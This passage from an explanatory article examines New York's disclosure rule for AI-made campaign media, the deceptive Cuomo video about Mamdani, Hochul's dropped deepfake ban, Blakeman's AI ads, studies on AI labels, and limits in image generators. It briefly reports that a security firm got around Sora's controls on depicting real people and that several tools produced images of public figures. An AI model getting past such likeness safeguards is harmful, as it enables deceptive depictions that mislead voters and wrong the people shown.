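The disclosure rule gives its main remedy to candidates. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears without consent in unlabeled deceptive media can ask the state supreme court, which is a trial court in New York, to order the publisher to stop distributing it. The candidate can also recover reasonable court costs and lawyers' fees. The rule itself provides for no damages or fines.

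Courts give these cases priority. Before an election, the judge must grant a preliminary order if the candidate is more likely than not to win and a workable remedy exists. To win, the candidate must prove the use of deceptive media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The paragraph on lawsuits still refers to publishers who "knew or should have known", but it applies only to media that violates the rule, and since the 2024 change a violation requires actual knowledge. The "should have known" standard therefore seems to give candidates little help.

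Mamdani could have sued over the video because it shows his likeness. Nobody had the same right to sue over the city-jobs ad, since the only candidate known to appear in it had agreed to it. But suing over the video would have achieved little. Cuomo's campaign had already taken it down, and a court order against the campaign would not have removed the copies that millions of people may have seen on other people's accounts.

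The other route was a complaint to the State Board of Elections, which investigates complaints under the Election Law. There is no public sign that anyone filed one about the video. Common Cause made its statement to the press. When the state Democratic Party complained to the board about Blakeman's AI ads in August 2026, neither *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman's AI use* (City & State, 2026) nor *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) mentioned an earlier complaint about Cuomo. In May 2026, City & State had described the law as still untested.

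Mamdani's campaign was willing to file complaints. On 3 November, the day before the election, it filed one that named Cuomo and his campaign and led to an inquiry by the city's Campaign Finance Board, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Board Probes Pro-Cuomo PACs Spearheaded by Finance CEOs* (2025). That inquiry concerned possible illegal coordination with political committees that had spent more than $20 million supporting Cuomo. The missing label may not have seemed worth pursuing, since the video had already been deleted and had embarrassed Cuomo's campaign.

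Alex Bores, whom Particle.news credits as the author of the disclosure law, thinks that penalties after an election come too late to deter candidates. In his view, a candidate who has won can treat a fine as a small price for the office, and one who has lost has little left to protect. Bores wants a way to get deceptive ads taken down quickly, before people vote.

He is right about the incentives, and the court procedure already does part of what he wants, but it depends on a candidate being willing to sue in the last days of a race. A judge who has only a day or two to decide whether an ad is satire will also sometimes suppress a legitimate joke, and nobody can undo that after the election. Removal did little to contain the Cuomo video. The campaign deleted it faster than any court could have acted, but copies still spread widely. A notice inside the picture would have stayed with the copies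 unless someone cropped it out.

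## Labels, bans and limits in the AI tools: the debate after the video

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed going beyond disclosure and banning some AI-made campaign material. In her State of the State address, she backed a law that would bar campaigns from spreading AI-generated images of people, including opponents, without their consent in the 90 days before an election, Newsday reported. Her office cited the Cuomo video as an example of the damage AI could do in politics, according to Gothamist.

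### The proposed ban

New York State's *Public Protection and General Government Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support*, which accompanied her budget, contains the terms of the ban. It would have barred anyone, not only campaigns, from publishing materially deceptive media in those 90 days to influence an election, unless the person depicted had consented in writing. The ban would have applied to publishers who "reasonably should know" that the media was deceptive, a looser standard than the "actual knowledge" in the disclosure rule.

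The bill would also have required political communications containing such media to include provenance data, information in the file that identifies the user who made or altered it. That data might have settled who made the Cuomo video if it had survived copying. A companion measure would have required platforms such as Meta and X to preserve similar tags on AI content generally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026).

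The case for a ban rests largely on timing. A label leaves false footage in circulation, and *Tracker*, a list of state deepfake laws from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that there may be no time to debunk a deepfake released days or hours before an election. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the 2024 disclosure bill, supported the ban on broader grounds. Schwach's *Hochul wants to ban AI in political campaigns* quotes her as saying that everyone, including candidates, deserves "the dignity of not being depicted through AI-generated imagery". Her argument would cover an obvious cartoon as well as a convincing fake, but the bill applied only to materially deceptive media, which has to look or sound real.

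The ban would have covered only part of the Cuomo video. The campaign posted it 13 days before the election, so if a court had found the opening convincing, the campaign would have needed Mamdani's written consent to show him eating rice. But the shoplifter in the keffiyeh and the pimp don't depict real people, so the campaign wouldn't have needed consent to show them. By cutting Mamdani out, it could have kept two of the three images that drew the strongest accusations of racism. Schwach describes a similar case in Queens, where the campaign of Jonathan David Rinaldi, a Republican candidate for City Council, posted videos of AI-generated locals praising him. Rinaldi denied making them.

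### The free-speech objection

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, told Gothamist that the proposal was "blatantly unconstitutional". She argued that the First Amendment protects offensive speech whether a person or an AI system produces it. Other civil liberties advocates said that much of what Hochul wanted to stop was already illegal, since impersonation, forgery and fraud are crimes. Those laws would be hard to apply to the Cuomo video, because the campaign posted it under its own name.

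Strossen also suggested that Hochul wanted free speech for herself but not for others. The governor's press office had posted an AI-generated "Wrath of Kath" tour poster of her in a black leather jacket, and her State of the State address had featured an image of her as Rambo with a machine gun. A spokesperson answered that these were not campaign ads. A better answer would have been that Hochul had consented to the images, since the ban concerned people who had not. Her consent weakens the charge of hypocrisy but doesn't affect the constitutional argument.

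Hochul's office said the proposal targeted "malicious deep fakes that impersonate real people" and would not jail comedians. But as the memorandum summarizes it, the proposal requires an intent to influence the election, which nearly every political ad has, and does not require malice or harm to anyone. The summary also does not mention satire, which the disclosure rule exempts.

A federal court had already ruled on a comparable law, California's AB 2839. Passed in 2024, it restricted materially deceptive media about candidates in the 120 days before an election and required a label even on satire. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 on First Amendment grounds, partly because the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. New York's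 disclosure rule also ties the size of the notice to other text on the screen, but it exempts satire. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, but judges declined to grant a preliminary injunction, partly because his labeled parodies fell outside the law.

The California ruling does not bind New York courts, and Hochul's consent rule differed from California's law. Still, Strossen was probably right that the ban would have been at serious risk of being struck down, because it would have let a politician veto a realistic depiction even if the ad clearly labeled it as fake.

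### What the legislature did

The legislature dropped the ban. Both houses' versions of the budget bill, New York State Senate's *9005--B* (2026) and New York State Assembly's *10005--B* (2026), list it as "intentionally omitted", as does the final text, New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026). Hochul signed the bill on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). The bills contain no explanation. The Assembly's version also left out most of the governor's other proposals in that bill, so the omission is weak evidence that legislators shared Strossen's objection. The ban would have taken effect on 1 January 2027, after the race for governor.

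Narrower bills had mixed results. Gonzalez's proposal to require provenance data in political communications cleared the Senate elections committee, but FastDemocracy's *S 7963* (2025) lists its last recorded action as a referral to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The Senate did pass a wider bill on identifying AI-generated content online, according to the Office of Sen. Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (2026). A law requiring labels on AI-generated "synthetic performers" in advertisements took effect on 9 June, according to Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’* (2026). That law was written for commercial advertising, so a campaign can still argue that it does not have to label AI-generated criminals in a political ad.

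In November, Hochul herself raised free speech when she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that the platforms' answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have covered artistic and expressive material. Gonzalez was one of the bill's sponsors. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI regulation will be a key topic* that Hochul said days after the veto that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address.

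### Blakeman's ads

The disclosure rule was therefore still New York's main control on AI in campaign ads during the 2026 race for governor. Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive and Hochul's Republican opponent, tested it harder than Cuomo had. In May he posted an AI-generated, *South Park*-style cartoon of Hochul and Mamdani facing an angry town hall over green energy rules. The cartoon Mamdani says that higher utility costs are "actually a good thing because they encourage behavior change". The video used AI recreations of both politicians' voices to deliver lines they had not said.

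Blakeman's post had no AI label until City & State asked about it. His spokesperson replied, "This video is satire and requires no legal disclaimer." The campaign then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post but not to the video.

Nobody could mistake the cartoon's drawings for real footage, but the election lawyer Sarah Steiner was concerned that an average viewer might think it used genuine recordings of the two politicians. Her concern is reasonable, because the law covers media that is convincing "visually or audibly" and a politician might well defend higher prices as a way to change behavior. The people in the Cuomo video look more lifelike, but the lines come from criminals whom nobody would take for real supporters. The cartoon could therefore mislead viewers more about what a politician had said, even though it looks less real.

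It also exposes a weakness in generic labels. The drawings already make the use of AI obvious, so a viewer who reads "Made with AI" learns nothing new and may still believe the quotation is real. The wording the law requires, "This video has been manipulated", is only slightly better. A notice that Hochul and Mamdani never said these words would correct the likely mistake, but the law does not require one.

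Blakeman kept posting AI videos. Newsday identified at least 17 posted between 1 January and 17 July that appeared to contain AI-generated material, including ones that showed Hochul and Mamdani as thieves, professional movers and basketball players. Many had a disclosure only at the end, where viewers who stopped early would miss it, and some had none. In ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026), Blakeman said that a candidate in a large state had to use every available tool and that comedy had been part of campaigns since George Washington. ABC7 New York noted that AI ads are cheaper and that he might have less money than Hochul. One voter who watched the ads called them misleading, while another disliked them but said that everybody else was doing it.

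On 10 August the state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, complained to the State Board of Elections. Hughes reported that Jacobs accused Blakeman of breaking the disclosure rule and paying for the ads with public matching funds, and urged the board not to give such funds to a campaign that repeatedly violates the law. Losing public money might deter a campaign more than a court order to take down one video. The board declined to comment. On 1 September Blakeman posted another AI video, in which Hochul and Mamdani garden and ride bikes together as if in a drug commercial. Cole mentioned the complaint the next day but reported no decision, and how the board resolved it is unclear.

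### What labels do to viewers

Supporters of labels assume that viewers who know an ad is artificial will discount it. The experiments suggest that viewers become more suspicious, but often of the wrong person, and that the message may still persuade them.

Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about a thousand people ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, viewers who saw the disclaimer found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing. With attack ads, viewers were more likely to turn against the sponsor than against the target. On this evidence, a label on the Cuomo video would have hurt Cuomo.

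That gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, and it can also penalize harmless uses of AI. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one made without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Larger type reduced trust further, but many viewers missed the notice in smaller type. Consultants make these ads and have an interest in looser rules, but the result fits the New York University finding.

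*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points overall, and the AI label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

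*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,861 people in which an AI label did make a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate, though the wider effects were limited. The two results are compatible, since a reader can trust a text less and still be persuaded by its argument. However, both experiments used written policy messages. An argument about student-athletes does not become false because AI wrote it, but a scene loses its value as evidence once viewers know it is fabricated, so labels may work better on realistic deepfakes than they did in these experiments.

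Labels also depend on campaigns using them. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for American office from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. Challengers used more than incumbents, a pattern that Blakeman and Hochul fit. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections did not use measurably less overall, though they used modestly less in federal races.

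These figures do not show that candidates broke the law. Most of the state laws cover only deceptive material, and a candidate who asks a chatbot to write a biography does not have to disclose that. The study also did not measure video. But it gives little reason to expect disclosure laws to make campaigns more cautious about AI in general.

### Limits in the AI tools

AI companies could also refuse to depict politicians. Their refusals take effect before anyone has seen the video, and the First Amendment does not restrict private companies as it restricts New York. But a campaign can still make the video if even one tool allows it.

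In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all fifteen, and that Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini, until recently one of the strictest, had begun to produce realistic images of several figures, including Cuomo. OpenAI's video app, Sora, was the most restrictive and showed real people only if they had opted in. However, the security company Reality Defender got around Sora's controls within a day of the app's release.

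Grok and Meta AI got Mamdani's face wrong because of technical limits rather than a refusal to depict him, so their errors gave him no lasting protection.

OpenAI had loosened its image rules earlier in 2025. Joanne Jang, then a senior employee there, argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures could opt out of being depicted by filling out a form. Her argument has some merit, because a company that blocks every fake depiction of a politician also blocks legitimate satire, and voters cannot overrule it. But an opt-out requires the person depicted to act, and they may learn of the problem only when an ad appears.

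Sora's rules were tightening and Gemini's had just loosened when the Tow Center tested them, so the results are a poor guide to what each product allows in late 2026. Blakeman's September video shows that a campaign could still obtain recognizable versions of Hochul and Mamdani almost a year after the tests. Like Hochul's ban, a rule about public figures would not have stopped anyone from generating the pimp or the shoplifter in Cuomo's video.

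### Is AI the wrong target?

Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, doubts that the technology is the main issue. "The means of deception matters less than the deception itself," he told City & State about Blakeman's cartoon. He pointed out that the ad offered no proof that Hochul or Mamdani had said the words, which should make voters suspicious however the campaign made it. He also worried that the focus on AI encourages people to dismiss anything they dislike as fake.

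The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view after examining every case in a database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. They estimated that content similar to each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. They also cited a count of misinformation about the American election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, were seven times as common as AI-generated material. They argue that false content succeeds mostly among people who already want to believe it.

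Their point about audiences fits the Cuomo video well, since many who praised it already disliked Mamdani. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that campaigns intend such ads less to persuade voters than to spread among online influencers who already support the campaign. The point about cost fits less well. Even if AI added little to the video's power to deceive, it made the video much cheaper, since filming the same scenes would have cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

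Public Citizen's warning about late deepfakes is still a good reply to Loge when the footage is realistic. A candidate shown taking a bribe in a fake video has to persuade voters not to trust their own eyes, and may have only a day to do it. A leaflet making the same accusation is easier to answer. Blakeman's cloned voices pose a milder version of this problem, because Hochul can deny the quotation but cannot easily reach everyone who heard it.

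Mamdani did not need to prove that he had never emptied a jail while the city burned. He might have wanted to answer the claims about drugs and prostitution, but he would have answered them the same way if Cuomo had made them in a speech. He had nothing to rebut in the scene of him eating rice with his hands, because he does eat that way.
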